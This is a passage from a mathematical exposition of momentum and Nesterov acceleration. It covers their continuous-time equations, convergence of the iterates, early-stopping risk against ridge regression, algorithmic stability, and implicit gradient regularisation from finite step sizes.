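and along which the loss gap is at most $2D^2/t^p$. At $p=2$ this is Nesterov's equation. The others are the same curve with $t$ replaced by $t^{p/2}$, as one can check by the chain rule. *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* (2015) calls this time dilation and is frank about its limits: a fast rate in continuous time is of little interest without a discrete method that matches it.

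So the family doesn't refute the objection, but it separates the curve, which is a property of the method, from the speed, which depends on how fast a discretisation can follow the curve. With gradients alone, the largest usable value of $p$ is 2. Higher values become usable if the algorithm may also compute higher derivatives of the loss, and the framework led to new methods that do so.

It also suggests adapting the step size to the speed. *Time-adaptive Lagrangian Variational Integrators for Accelerated Optimization on Manifolds* (2022) reports that, in an earlier computational study, discretisations that did this and also preserved the geometry of the mechanical system were more efficient and robust than fixed-step versions and Nesterov's method.

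### The term that separates Nesterov from heavy ball

A different weakness of the small-step limit is that it erases a distinction that matters in practice. For strongly convex losses, set the momentum coefficient of both methods to $\beta=(1-\sqrt{\mu\eta})/(1+\sqrt{\mu\eta})$. Both then have the limit

$$w''+2\sqrt\mu\,w'+\nabla L(w)=0.$$

Nesterov's method accelerates from any starting point, while heavy ball is guaranteed to accelerate only near the minimum. Lessard and colleagues showed in 2016 that heavy ball can even fail to converge at some step sizes when the loss is strongly convex.

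Shi, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Acceleration Phenomenon via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, traced the difference to one small term. If $w(k)$ now denotes the point where Nesterov's method computes its gradient, the update is that of heavy ball with an additional

$$-\beta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla L(w(k))-\nabla L(w(k-1))\bigr).$$

The two gradients differ by about $\sqrt\eta\,\nabla^2L(w)\,w'$, where $\nabla^2L$ is the Hessian. The extra term is therefore of order $\eta^{1.5}$, compared with $\eta$ for the terms that survive in the limit. Shi and colleagues keep the terms one order higher and obtain

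$$w''+2\sqrt\mu\,w'+\sqrt\eta\,\nabla^2L(w)\,w'+(1+\sqrt{\mu\eta})\,\nabla L(w)=0$$

for Nesterov's method. The equation for heavy ball is identical except that the Hessian term is missing. They call these high-resolution equations. (Further finite-step corrections to heavy ball belong with the correction terms discussed later.)

The Hessian term acts as friction that increases with curvature, so it damps motion most in the steep directions, where oscillation is worst. The effect can be calculated exactly for a single mode of curvature $s$. When the mode oscillates, each update multiplies its amplitude by $\sqrt\beta$ under heavy ball, regardless of curvature, and by $\sqrt{\beta(1-\eta s)}$ under Nesterov's method. One of the paper's examples is the loss $0.005\,w_1^2+w_2^2$, which has curvatures 0.01 and 2. With $\eta=0.25$, the oscillation in the steep direction shrinks over 20 updates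 to 37% of its size under heavy ball and to 0.04% under Nesterov's method. In the paper's runs, heavy ball oscillated throughout, while the loss under Nesterov's method fell steadily after about 50 updates.

The same algebra corrects the earlier account of the 1983 method on strongly convex quadratics. At a fixed step size $\eta$, the method's error contains a factor $(1-\eta s)^{k/2}$, which decays exponentially in $k$. The equation with friction $3/t$ does not capture this decay because the factor tends to 1 at any fixed $t$ as $\eta$ goes to zero.

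Shi and colleagues' convergence theorems fit the lesson about relabelling well. They prove the same continuous-time rate, $e^{-\sqrt\mu\,t/4}$, for both high-resolution equations, and the results differ only after discretisation. Their proof for Nesterov's method allows $\eta=1/(4C)$, but the one for heavy ball needs $\eta=\mu/(16C^2)$. A stability analysis of the two equations gives the same orders of magnitude for $\eta$. If $C/\mu=100$, their bounds shrink tenfold in about 280 updates for Nesterov's method and 3,700 for heavy ball. These are worst-case guarantees, and heavy ball can do much better on some problems, including quadratics.

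The high-resolution equation also led to a new result about the 1983 method on merely convex losses. The smallest squared gradient norm among the first $k$ iterates falls at least as fast as $1/k^3$, whereas the bound on the loss implies only $1/k^2$. The proof depends on the Hessian term.

### An equation without a limit

Muehlebach and Jordan (2019), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Nesterov Acceleration*, do without small steps altogether. They start from an equation and discretise it with a step of length 1. In the strongly convex case, with $\kappa=C/\mu$, the equation is

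$$w''+2d\,w'+\frac1C\nabla L(w+\beta w')=0,\qquad d=\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa+1},\quad \beta=\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}.$$

Let $u(k)$ be the velocity. The semi-implicit Euler method with step 1 updates it to

$$u(k+1)=(1-2d)\,u(k)-\frac1C\nabla L\bigl(w(k)+\beta u(k)\bigr)$$

and then sets $w(k+1)=w(k)+u(k+1)$. Since $1-2d=\beta$ and $u(k)=w(k)-w(k-1)$, this is exactly Nesterov's method with constant momentum and $\eta=1/C$. A similar equation with time-dependent coefficients reproduces the 1983 version.

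Evaluating the gradient ahead of the current position has the same effect as the Hessian term. The difference between $\nabla L(w+\beta w')$ and $\nabla L(w)$ is $\beta$ times the average Hessian between the two points, multiplied by the velocity $w'$, so it acts as friction. The constant part of the friction, $2d$, and the weight of the curvature part, $\beta$, add up to 1. At $\kappa=100$ they are 0.18 and 0.82, so on badly conditioned problems most of the friction depends on the curvature.

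This reading answers the worry that a limit doesn't apply to the large steps used in practice. Muehlebach and Jordan prove accelerated convergence for the equation, at a rate of at least $1/(2\sqrt\kappa)-1/(4\kappa)$, and for its discretisation at any step length up to 1. The explanation is limited, however, because the equation's coefficients already contain $C$ and $\kappa$ in exactly the combination that yields Nesterov's method. Muehlebach and Jordan also say that their convergence proof for the discrete version gives no further insight into why the discretisation preserves the rate.

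### Do the iterates converge?

These bounds all concern the loss. If the loss has a single minimiser, the parameters must approach it. But if it has many, as least squares does with more parameters than examples, the loss can tend to its minimum while the parameters keep drifting among the minimisers. Gradient descent is known to converge to a single point. For friction $r/t$ with $r>3$, mathematicians had used the finite integral above to prove the same. That argument does not work at $r=3$, the value Nesterov proposed, and the question stayed open until October 2025.

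The equation came first. On 21 October 2025 Ernest Ryu announced a proof on X, found with heavy use of ChatGPT, that its solution converges to one minimiser in finite dimensions. Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, give the argument, which takes about a page. The solution stays bounded, so it must keep returning near at least one point. Suppose that there are two such points, $z_1$ and $z_2$, both necessarily minimisers. Write the energy from the rate proof once with $z_1$ in place of $\hat w$ and once with $z_2$. Each version decreases and is never negative, so each has a limit, and so does their difference $H(t)$. In the difference the loss cancels, as does the square of the velocity. What remains is

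$$t\,h'+2h=H(t),\qquad h(t)=\|w(t)-z_1\|^2-\|w(t)-z_2\|^2.$$

Multiplying by $t$ turns the left-hand side into the derivative of $t^2h$, and integrating shows that $h$ converges to half the limit of $H$. But $h$ is close to $-\|z_1-z_2\|^2$ whenever $w(t)$ is close to $z_1$, and close to $+\|z_1-z_2\|^2$ whenever $w(t)$ is close to $z_2$. Since $h$ converges, it cannot keep returning close to both values unless they are equal, so $z_1=z_2$.

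Within three days, two teams had proved convergence for the algorithm too. *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) builds on Ryu's first post and proves that the iterates converge weakly in any Hilbert space, which in finite dimensions is ordinary convergence. Boţ and colleagues sent their manuscript to Jang and Ryu on 24 October, the day Ryu announced a proof for the finite-dimensional algorithm. Each team describes the other's work on the algorithm as independent. Boţ and colleagues add that the problem was still unsolved for the algorithm when they submitted their first version, and that Jang and Ryu's proof was later simplified using a lemma they pointed out.

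Boţ and colleagues also extend the result to FISTA, the version of Nesterov's method for losses with a non-smooth part, such as a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. Jang and Ryu extend it to the optimized gradient method, a variant whose guarantee is twice as good as Nesterov's. Neither result gives the rate at which the iterates approach their limit.

Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of the arguments ChatGPT produced were wrong. They asked it to develop the promising ones, and it eventually produced the final proof. The decisive idea was to subtract the two energies, which Ryu and other specialists had missed in earlier attempts. Jang and Ryu also credit the use of the differential equation, since later versions of the model failed to prove the discrete result directly. An early version of their paper also claimed partial results for $r$ between 1 and 3. They withdrew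 these after finding an error in a machine-generated argument that they had checked less carefully, and they describe that range as completely open. For $r$ below 1, the solution can fail to converge.

Later papers have reused the comparison of two limit points. *The iterates of FISTA converge even under inexact computations and stochastic gradients* (2025) extends the theorem to those two settings, and *A Nesterov-Accelerated Primal-Dual Splitting Algorithm for Convex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2026) uses the comparison for an accelerated primal-dual method.

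Proving that the iterates converge does not establish which minimiser they reach, and this matters for generalisation. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Methods in the affine-quadratic case* (2025) shows that, for a class of problems that includes least squares, the accelerated and ordinary methods converge to the same point, the solution closest to the start. Nesterov's method started at zero therefore finds the least-squares solution of smallest norm, just as gradient descent does. Outside this class, the two methods can reach different minimisers, and the paper gives a two-dimensional example.

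## Early stopping with momentum

Nesterov's method and gradient descent end at the same least-squares solution, so momentum can change the test error only if training stops before convergence. Sheng and Ali solved both momentum equations for least squares, and their solutions give the bias and variance at every moment of training. The modes separate as they do under gradient flow. Only the residual factor $g$, the share of a mode still unlearned, differs from its gradient-flow value of $e^{-ts}$.

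### A decaying wave and a damped cosine

For a mode with eigenvalue $s$, Nesterov's equation becomes

$$g''+\frac3t\,g'+s\,g=0,\qquad g(0)=1,\quad g'(0)=0.$$

Try a power series $g=\sum_j a_jt^{2j}$. Collecting the terms with the same power of $t$ gives $4j(j+1)\,a_j=-s\,a_{j-1}$, and with $x=t\sqrt s$ the series is the Bessel factor from the previous section:

$$g=1-\frac{x^2}{8}+\frac{x^4}{192}-\dots=\frac{2J_1(x)}{x}.$$

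For large $x$, $J_1(x)$ is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi x)}\,\cos(x-3\pi/4)$, a wave whose amplitude falls as $1/\sqrt x$. Dividing by $x$ makes the amplitude of $g$ fall as $x^{-3/2}$.

The factor reaches zero at $x\approx3.83$, where the mode's coefficient equals its least-squares value. It then falls to $-0.132$ at $x\approx5.14$, where the coefficient is 13% larger than its least-squares value. The factor rises again to $+0.064$ at $x\approx8.42$ and continues to oscillate with decreasing amplitude.

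Heavy ball has constant friction $2\sqrt\mu$, where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$. Sheng and Ali assume that $\mu$ is positive, which rules out models with more parameters than examples. Substituting $g=e^{-\sqrt\mu\,t}h$ removes the friction term and leaves $h''+(s-\mu)h=0$, a pure oscillation. With $\omega=\sqrt{s-\mu}$, the starting conditions then give

$$g=e^{-\sqrt\mu\,t}\left(\cos\omega t+\frac{\sqrt\mu}{\omega}\sin\omega t\right).$$

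This damped cosine first overshoots at $\omega t=\pi$, by $e^{-\pi\sqrt\mu/\omega}$. The overshoot is 4% for a mode whose eigenvalue is twice the smallest and 73% for one whose eigenvalue is a hundred times the smallest. Under Nesterov's equation every mode overshoots by the same 13%, because a mode begins to move at a time of about $1/\sqrt s$, when the friction $3/t$ is about $3\sqrt s$, which is proportional to the mode's frequency.

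### The risk along the path

For any method that shrinks each mode separately, the risk is

$$\text{Risk}(t)=\sum_i\left[c_i^2\,g_i^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-g_i)^2}{s_i}\right],$$

where $c_i$ is again the true signal in mode $i$. (Sheng and Ali state this rule correctly in the proof of their first lemma. Their printed formula for Nesterov's method omits the $1/n$, and the one for heavy ball interchanges $g$ and $1-g$.)

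For a mode with $s=0.01$ and a step size $\eta=1$, all the flows are at time 20 after 20 updates, since the momentum methods advance by $\sqrt\eta=1$ per update. The last column gives the factor that multiplies $\sigma^2/n$ in the variance, and this factor is 100 at convergence.

| Method | Residual factor | Variance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.82 | 3.3 |
| Nesterov | 0.58 | 18 |
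| Heavy ball, $\mu=0.01$ | 0.41 | 35 |
| Heavy ball, $\mu=0.0001$ | −0.26 | 158 |

Nesterov's method has fitted more than twice as much of the signal as gradient flow, with more than five times the noise variance. In the last row, heavy ball has overshot so far that the mode is noisier than in the converged solution.

Momentum is slower at first. After $k$ updates, gradient flow has fitted a fraction of about $k\eta s$ of a weak mode and Nesterov's flow about $k^2\eta s/8$, so Nesterov's flow has fitted more only after eight updates.

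Kindermann (2021), in *Optimal-order convergence of Nesterov acceleration for linear ill-posed problems*, found the exact residual factor of the discrete algorithm. It is the product of $(1-\eta s)^{(k+1)/2}$, which is the decay missing from the flow, and a ratio of Gegenbauer polynomials, a standard family of orthogonal polynomials. The ratio tends to the Bessel factor as $\eta$ goes to zero. In the example, the extra decay reduces the overshoot to about $-0.10$ near update 50.

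### A narrower window for stopping

With a single mode, momentum can't change the lowest achievable risk. Each method's residual factor falls continuously from 1 to 0, so each passes through the ideal value at some time. With several modes, the methods reach different combinations of residual factors.

The earlier two-mode example had eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, a signal of size 1 in each mode and $\sigma^2/n=0.01$. With $\eta=1$, the flow formulas give these total risks:

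| Updates | Gradient flow | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.838 | 0.799 |
| 22 | 0.693 | 0.510 |
| 38 | 0.578 | 0.997 |
| 51 | 0.530 | 1.309 |
| 69 | 0.510 | 1.030 |
| 84 | 0.519 | 0.889 |
| 200 | 0.776 | 0.997 |

Both methods reach a minimum risk of 0.510, but Nesterov's takes a third as many updates. Gradient flow stays within 10% of its minimum from about update 42 to update 108, whereas Nesterov's flow does so only from update 18 to update 27. Someone who measures validation error every 50 updates would find a risk of 0.53 with gradient flow. With Nesterov's flow, their first two checks would give 1.31 and 0.99, and they would miss the minimum. Nesterov's curve also has a second dip at update 84, and a stopping rule that missed the first dip could stop there instead.

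The sharper filter sometimes helps. If only the strong mode carries signal, Nesterov's flow reaches a best risk of 0.0102, compared with 0.0114 for gradient flow. When the strong mode's residual first nears zero, Nesterov's flow has fitted less than 2% of the weak mode. This advantage depends on having a single strong eigenvalue, because the residuals of modes with different eigenvalues cross zero at different times.

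### Tuned momentum against tuned ridge

Suppose again that the signal has the same expected size in every direction, so that ridge with the ideal penalty $\lambda^*$ is optimal. Sheng and Ali proved that the average risk of Nesterov's flow, stopped at its best time, is at most 1.5991 times that of optimal ridge. The corresponding constant for gradient flow is 1.0786.

The larger constant comes entirely from the first overshoot. In a mode with $z=s/\lambda^*$, the ratio of the two risks is

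$$(1+z)\left[g^2+\frac{(1-g)^2}{z}\right]=1+\frac{\bigl((1+z)g-1\bigr)^2}{z}.$$

For any stopping time, $g$ reaches the bottom of its first overshoot, $g=-d$ with $d=0.1323$, at some value of $z$. The ratio there is $1+(1+d+dz)^2/z$, which is at least $(1+2d)^2=1.599$, with equality at $z=(1+d)/d\approx8.6$. The worst-case ratio is therefore at least $1.599$ for every stopping time, and stopping at $t\approx1.755/\sqrt{\lambda^*}$ attains this bound.

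The true gap is probably smaller on most data sets. In the argument, the worst eigenvalue can depend on the stopping time, but real data have fixed eigenvalues, and the user can choose the stopping time to suit them. For instance, if all the eigenvalues were equal, the flow could match optimal ridge exactly.

The stopping times that give the two constants are about $0.46/(\eta\lambda^*)$ updates for gradient flow and about $1.755/\sqrt{\eta\lambda^*}$ for Nesterov's flow. At $\eta\lambda^*=0.001$, these are 460 and 55 updates, so momentum needs far fewer. Above $\eta\lambda^*\approx0.07$, where the noise is so strong that gradient flow needs fewer than seven updates, momentum takes longer.

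For heavy ball, Sheng and Ali's bound depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and is always more than $8\kappa^{2/3}$. At $\kappa=100$ it is about 188, which is too large to be informative about accuracy. They suspect that the bound is this large because of their proof, since heavy ball and Nesterov's method behaved similarly in their numerical examples.

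### No constant for the whole path

If gradient flow at time $t$ is matched to ridge with $\lambda=1/t$, its risk is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. Nesterov's residual factor depends on $t^2s$ instead of $ts$, so its natural match is $\lambda=1/t^2$, or $1/(\eta k^2)$ after $k$ updates. Under this match, however, no constant bounds Nesterov's risk relative to that of ridge along the whole path.

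With $x=t\sqrt s$ as before, ridge leaves a fraction $1/(1+x^2)$ of a mode unlearned, so its squared bias falls as $x^{-4}$ for large $x$. Nesterov's squared bias oscillates, and its peaks fall only as $x^{-3}$. The ratio of Nesterov's squared bias to that of ridge therefore grows without limit at these peaks, and is about 13, 21 and 30 at the first three after $x=0$. When the noise is weak enough, the ratio of total risks there is almost as large.

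In their summary, Sheng and Ali attribute the failure to the fast-growing variance of accelerated methods, but their calculation fails at the bias term. At $\lambda=1/t^2$, the variance of Nesterov's flow is at most about 1.38 times that of ridge. The problem comes from strong modes, which keep oscillating after ridge has almost completely fitted them.

A weaker guarantee holds at every time. The expected squared distance between the Nesterov and ridge solutions is at most 0.7657 times the expected squared length of the ridge solution. This constant is almost exactly $(7/8)^2$ and comes from the start of training, when ridge has fitted a fraction $t^2s$ of a mode and Nesterov's flow has fitted only an eighth as much. The constant for heavy ball is 25, so the bound allows its solution to be far from the ridge solution.

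Sheng and Ali illustrated the theory with $n=500$, $p=100$ and eigenvalues proportional to $i^{-\nu}$ for $\nu=0.1$, $0.5$, $1$ and $2$, which gives condition numbers from 1.6 to 10,000. The squared length of the true coefficient vector equalled the noise variance. For $\nu=0.1$ and $0.5$, the ridge bias fell faster than the accelerated bias early in training. For $\nu=1$ and $2$, the accelerated bias fell faster later, the variance rose quickly, and the risk clearly oscillated. They computed the plots from the flow formulas, so the plots don't show how well the flows describe the algorithms.

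### Fewer updates for the same error

Pagliana and Rosasco (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces*, analysed the discrete algorithms and the error on new inputs. In their basic setting, the excess test error after $k$ updates is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\frac1k+\frac kn\quad\text{for gradient descent},\qquad \frac1{k^2}+\frac{k^2}{n}\quad\text{for the accelerated methods}.$$

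The first term bounds the bias, and the second bounds the variance. Gradient descent balances them after about $\sqrt n$ updates, and the accelerated methods do so after about $n^{1/4}$. With 10,000 examples, this is on the order of 100 updates for gradient descent and 10 for the accelerated methods. Both then have an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, the best order any method can achieve in this setting. The bounds don't specify the constants, so the actual errors may still differ.

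Their heavy-ball variant changes its step size and momentum at every update, so that its friction decreases over time, as in Nesterov's method. It therefore doesn't require the smallest eigenvalue to be positive, and its guarantee has no factor that grows with the condition number.

The experiments compared the accelerated methods with gradient descent on synthetic problems with 100 noisy training examples, repeated 50 times. The accelerated methods reached their lowest error sooner, but it was no lower than gradient descent's. On the easiest problem, whose signal was most concentrated in the strong modes, gradient descent performed about as well as the accelerated methods. Tests on a real regression data set, with two different kernels, gave similar results.

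The oscillating filter has a limitation on easy problems. Suppose the signal in each mode is $s^m$ times a bounded amount, so a larger $m$ means more signal in the strong modes. Ridge saturates at $m=1$, but stopped gradient descent never saturates. Pagliana and Rosasco proved that the corresponding limit for Nesterov's method is at least 1/2 and expected it to be above 1, but left its exact value open.

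Kindermann derived a limit of 3/4 for the usual momentum coefficient $(k-1)/(k+2)$, which matches the Bessel factor's decay as $(t^2s)^{-3/4}$. Beyond 3/4, the error rate of the discrete algorithm keeps improving, but more slowly than the optimal rate, because the extra factor $(1-\eta s)^{(k+1)/2}$ behaves like gradient descent. At $m=2$, if the data contain an error of size $\delta$, the solution error shrinks as $\delta^{0.80}$ for gradient descent, $\delta^{0.73}$ for Nesterov's method and $\delta^{0.67}$ for ridge. Replacing the 2 in the coefficient with a larger number $b$ raises the limit to $(b+1)/4$.

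In *Convergence Rates of First and Higher Order Dynamics*, Boţ, Dong and colleagues (2018) also proved optimal rates for the differential equations under standard conditions on the signal. They extended a theory that assumes the residual factor falls steadily, and allowed for overshooting by bounding the oscillating factor with a decreasing envelope.

### Finding the stopping point

The discrepancy principle, which stops when the residual falls to the noise level, is less reliable with momentum. With the usual coefficient, Kindermann proves optimal rates under this rule only up to $m=1/4$, but up to $m=3/4$ when the user knows $m$ and sets the stopping time in advance.

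An alternative is to estimate the test error at every update. Bellec and Tan (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*, do this from the training data alone, for gradient descent and for accelerated methods such as FISTA. Their estimates have an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ as $n$ and $p$ grow together, though the proof requires Gaussian inputs. Estimating at every update is useful with momentum because the good stopping times may span only a few updates.

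Exact formulas for the error on new inputs are better developed for methods without momentum. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (Cheng, 2026) gives accurate approximations for a broad class of filters, those that are analytic functions of the eigenvalue and satisfy a stability condition. The approximations hold even with infinitely many features, and the paper applies them to ridge, repeated ridge and gradient flow. The Bessel factor in Nesterov's flow is also analytic, so the theorem may extend to that flow if the factor satisfies the stability condition.

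### Sensitivity to a single training example

Variance measures how strongly the solution responds to noise in the labels. A related measure, uniform stability, is the largest change in loss on any example when one training example is replaced. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, proved that, in the worst case, the sum of this change and the remaining optimisation error can't fall below the best achievable statistical error, so a method that converges faster must be less stable. For quadratic losses, the change grows as $k/n$ under gradient descent and $k^2/n$ under Nesterov's method, like the variance terms of Pagliana and Rosasco.

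Chen and colleagues conjectured that the $k^2/n$ bound holds for all smooth convex losses. *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* (Attia and Koren, 2021) disproved this by constructing a loss on which the change grows exponentially in $k$, so that it stops shrinking with $n$ after about $\log n$ updates. The loss alternates between flat and steep stretches. When two runs are nearly identical, the one with more momentum pulls ahead on a flat stretch. On the next steep stretch, the slower run meets a larger gradient and becomes the faster one, and the gap grows with each reversal. This can't happen with least squares, which has the same curvature everywhere. The risk formulas in this section therefore don't guarantee that early stopping with Nesterov's method is safe for other convex losses.

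Keeping the momentum coefficient $\beta$ constant avoids the exponential growth in at least one setting. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) studies smooth convex losses, with one randomly chosen example per update. It measures the average distance between solutions, which is a weaker notion than uniform stability. Momentum worsens the bound by a factor of order $(1-\beta)^{-3/2}$, about 32 at $\beta=0.9$, but the excess test error can still reach the optimal order $1/\sqrt n$.

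In the linear-model experiments of *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), the gap between test and training loss was larger with momentum in every setting. A larger gap doesn't imply a higher test error, because momentum may also have lowered the training loss.

### When every update uses new data

With a fixed training set, all these methods approach the least-squares solution, which includes label noise, and momentum changes only how fast each mode fits that noise. In one-pass training, each update uses new examples with new noise, and later updates can partly remove the effect of earlier noise. Momentum can then reduce both the achievable error and the number of updates needed.

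Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, analysed this case for kernel regression with noisy labels and eigenvalues that fall as $j^{-q}$. Each update averages the gradient over a batch of $B$ new examples. After an initial phase, the excess test error without momentum is, up to constants,

$$(k\eta)^{-a}+\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{B},$$

where $a$ is larger for easier targets. The first term is signal not yet learned and the second is noise. Heavy ball with a constant coefficient $\beta$ follows the same formula with $\eta$ replaced by the effective step size $\eta/(1-\beta)$. It therefore offers the same trade-off between signal and noise, but it remains stable at larger effective step sizes, so the user can take fewer updates with larger batches at no cost in accuracy.

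Nesterov's method, also with constant $\beta$, improves the trade-off itself. When the effective step size is large, the noise term grows only as the $1/q$-th power of that step size, because the method's friction is strongest in the steep directions, where the gradient noise is also largest. For $a=0.3$ and $q=4$, the lowest error achievable with $D$ examples in total shrinks as $D^{-0.23}$ without momentum or with heavy ball, and as $D^{-0.32}$ with Nesterov's method at a batch size of about $D^{0.46}$. Simulations matched the predicted rates, and the methods ranked in the same order at large batch sizes when a ResNet-18 was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

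The constant coefficient matters here too. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains that with the rising coefficient of the 1983 method, errors in the stochastic gradients accumulate in the momentum and make training unstable.

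## Correction terms for a finite step size

The flows so far describe training in the limit of tiny steps, so they leave out any effect of the step size on the path. Backward error analysis can recover these effects by keeping $\eta$ finite and modifying the equation so that its solution stays closer to the actual iterates. Ordinary error analysis instead measures how far Euler's method strays from the original equation.

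### Matching a single step

Write $g$ for the gradient $\nabla L(w)$ and $H$ for the Hessian. Along gradient flow $w'=-g$, and differentiating again gives $w''=-Hw'=Hg$. After a time $\eta$ the flow has therefore reached

$$w-\eta g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg+O(\eta^3),$$

while one step of gradient descent ends at $w-\eta g$. To remove the difference, add a velocity of $-\frac\eta2Hg$ to the flow. Over a time $\eta$ it moves the parameters by $-\frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg$, which cancels the unwanted term. Since $Hg$ is half the gradient of $\|g\|^2$, the new equation is again a gradient flow, on a modified loss:

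$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-g-\frac\eta2Hg=-\nabla\Bigl(L+\frac\eta4\|\nabla L\|^2\Bigr).$$

The correction reduces the error of one step from order $\eta^2$ to order $\eta^3$, and the error at a fixed time from order $\eta$ to order $\eta^2$. In the one-parameter example with $s=1$, ten updates at $\eta=0.1$ took $w$ from 1 to 0.3487. The plain flow gives 0.3679 and the corrected flow 0.3499.

The next term in the velocity is $-\eta^2\bigl(\frac13H^2g+\frac1{12}T(g,g)\bigr)$, where $T$ is the third derivative of the loss. This term is not in general the gradient of any function, so there is generally no modified loss beyond the first correction.

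On the parabola $L=\frac12sw^2$ the modified loss is $\frac12(s+\eta s^2/2)w^2$, so the corrected flow decays at the rate $s+\eta s^2/2$. Descent multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta s$ per update, and the rate that reproduces this exactly is

$$-\frac{\ln(1-\eta s)}{\eta}=s+\frac{\eta s^2}{2}+\frac{\eta^2s^3}{3}+\dots$$

The table gives the decay per update, which is $\eta$ times the rate.

| $\eta s$ | Plain flow | Corrected flow | Exact |
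|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.1054 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.305 | 2.303 |
| 1.5 | 1.500 | 2.625 | no real value |

At $\eta s=1.5$ every update multiplies $w$ by $-0.5$, so descent crosses the minimum, which no real-valued flow in one dimension can do. Even ignoring the sign, the correction makes the flow less accurate. After one update, descent leaves 50% of the distance to the minimum, while the plain flow leaves 22% and the corrected flow 7%. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the series diverges when $\eta s>1$.

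### The argument that finite steps favour flat regions

In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) applied this calculation to deep learning. The length of the gradient is the slope of the loss surface, so the extra term penalises steep paths. They predicted that larger steps would lead training to flatter minima, and hence to lower test error and less sensitivity to changes in the weights.

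The prediction is indirect because the penalty is zero at every minimum. Barrett and Dherin point out that the modified loss has the same global minima as the original, and that local minima remain local minima. The penalty can only change the path that gradient descent takes to a minimum. This affects which minimum it reaches when there are many, as in overparameterised networks.

The two-layer linear network with one weight per layer shows how the bending works. Its loss is $L=\frac12(s-ab)^2$, and every point with $ab=s$ is a minimum. The squared gradient is $2(a^2+b^2)L$, so the modified loss is

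$$L\,\Bigl(1+\frac\eta2(a^2+b^2)\Bigr),$$

which favours small weights for as long as $L$ is positive. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance $\lambda=b^2-a^2$. Under the modified flow,

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=-\eta\,(s-ab)^2\,\lambda,$$

so the imbalance shrinks, as it does under discrete descent. A smaller imbalance also means a flatter minimum, because the sharpness there is $a^2+b^2=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2}$. But the effect can be slight. Starting from $a=1$ and $b=3$ with $\eta=0.05$, descent ends at a sharpness of 8.14 and the plain flow at 8.25, while the flattest minimum has a sharpness of 2.

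Barrett and Dherin ran gradient descent on this kind of model. With a moderate step size, it reached a different minimum than with small steps, and it stayed closer to the modified flow than to the original one. They also trained five-layer networks of 50 to 1,600 units per layer on handwritten digits, with step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5, and compared the networks when each had its highest test accuracy. Networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy, and lost less accuracy when random noise perturbed their weights. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 also had smaller gradients and higher accuracy with larger step sizes. When they added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with a coefficient they chose, the ResNet's test accuracy rose by more than 12%.

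"Implicit Gradient Regularization" concludes that the penalty is stronger in larger networks, but this only reflects how the paper writes the penalty, as $\eta m/4$ times the mean squared gradient over the $m$ parameters. The $m$ cancels, leaving $\eta/4$ times the squared gradient norm.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimated the coefficient from training runs instead of assuming it. They regressed the difference between the steps of gradient descent and the path of gradient flow on the gradient of the penalty. They did this to check a general method for detecting hidden penalties, and report that it recovered the predicted regularisation. They also reproduced the association between a larger coefficient, smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. The recovered coefficient confirms the Taylor expansion, which has to hold for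 small enough steps. It doesn't establish whether the penalty raises the accuracy, since a larger step size changes other things too.

### A direct test on a neural network

Barrett and Dherin could not calculate the range of step sizes over which the first correction is accurate, but believed it overlaps substantially with the range in common use. Cohen and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with $\eta=0.01$. They ran gradient descent, plain gradient flow and gradient flow with the penalty, and tracked the distance between their parameters, the training loss, the gradient norm and the outputs on two examples.

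While sharpness was below $2/\eta=200$, the penalised flow was visibly closer to gradient descent on all these measures, but the improvement was small because the plain flow was already a good approximation. After sharpness reached 200 and the iterates began to oscillate, both flows moved far from descent. A flow designed for the time-averaged path stayed close throughout.

The parabola shows why the correction can't work there. At $\eta s=2$, descent multiplies $w$ by $-1$ at each update, so it alternates between two points forever, whereas the corrected flow shrinks $w$ to 2% of its size in the time of one update. The flow therefore lacks the oscillation in the sharpest direction that pushes the sharpness back down in a neural network.

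The comparison may slightly understate the value of the penalty, because Cohen and colleagues start the flows only after the first 10 to 15 updates. They suggest that the penalty could help during those updates, when gradients are large, but they expect the difference to be negligible in the long run.

They also offer another explanation for the success of penalties added by hand. Suppose that someone runs descent with step size $\eta$ on $L+\frac\tau4\|\nabla L\|^2$, hoping to imitate a larger step size $\tau$. On a parabola each update multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta s-\frac12\eta\tau s^2$, and the iterates diverge once

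$$s>\frac{\sqrt{1+4\tau/\eta}-1}{\tau}.$$

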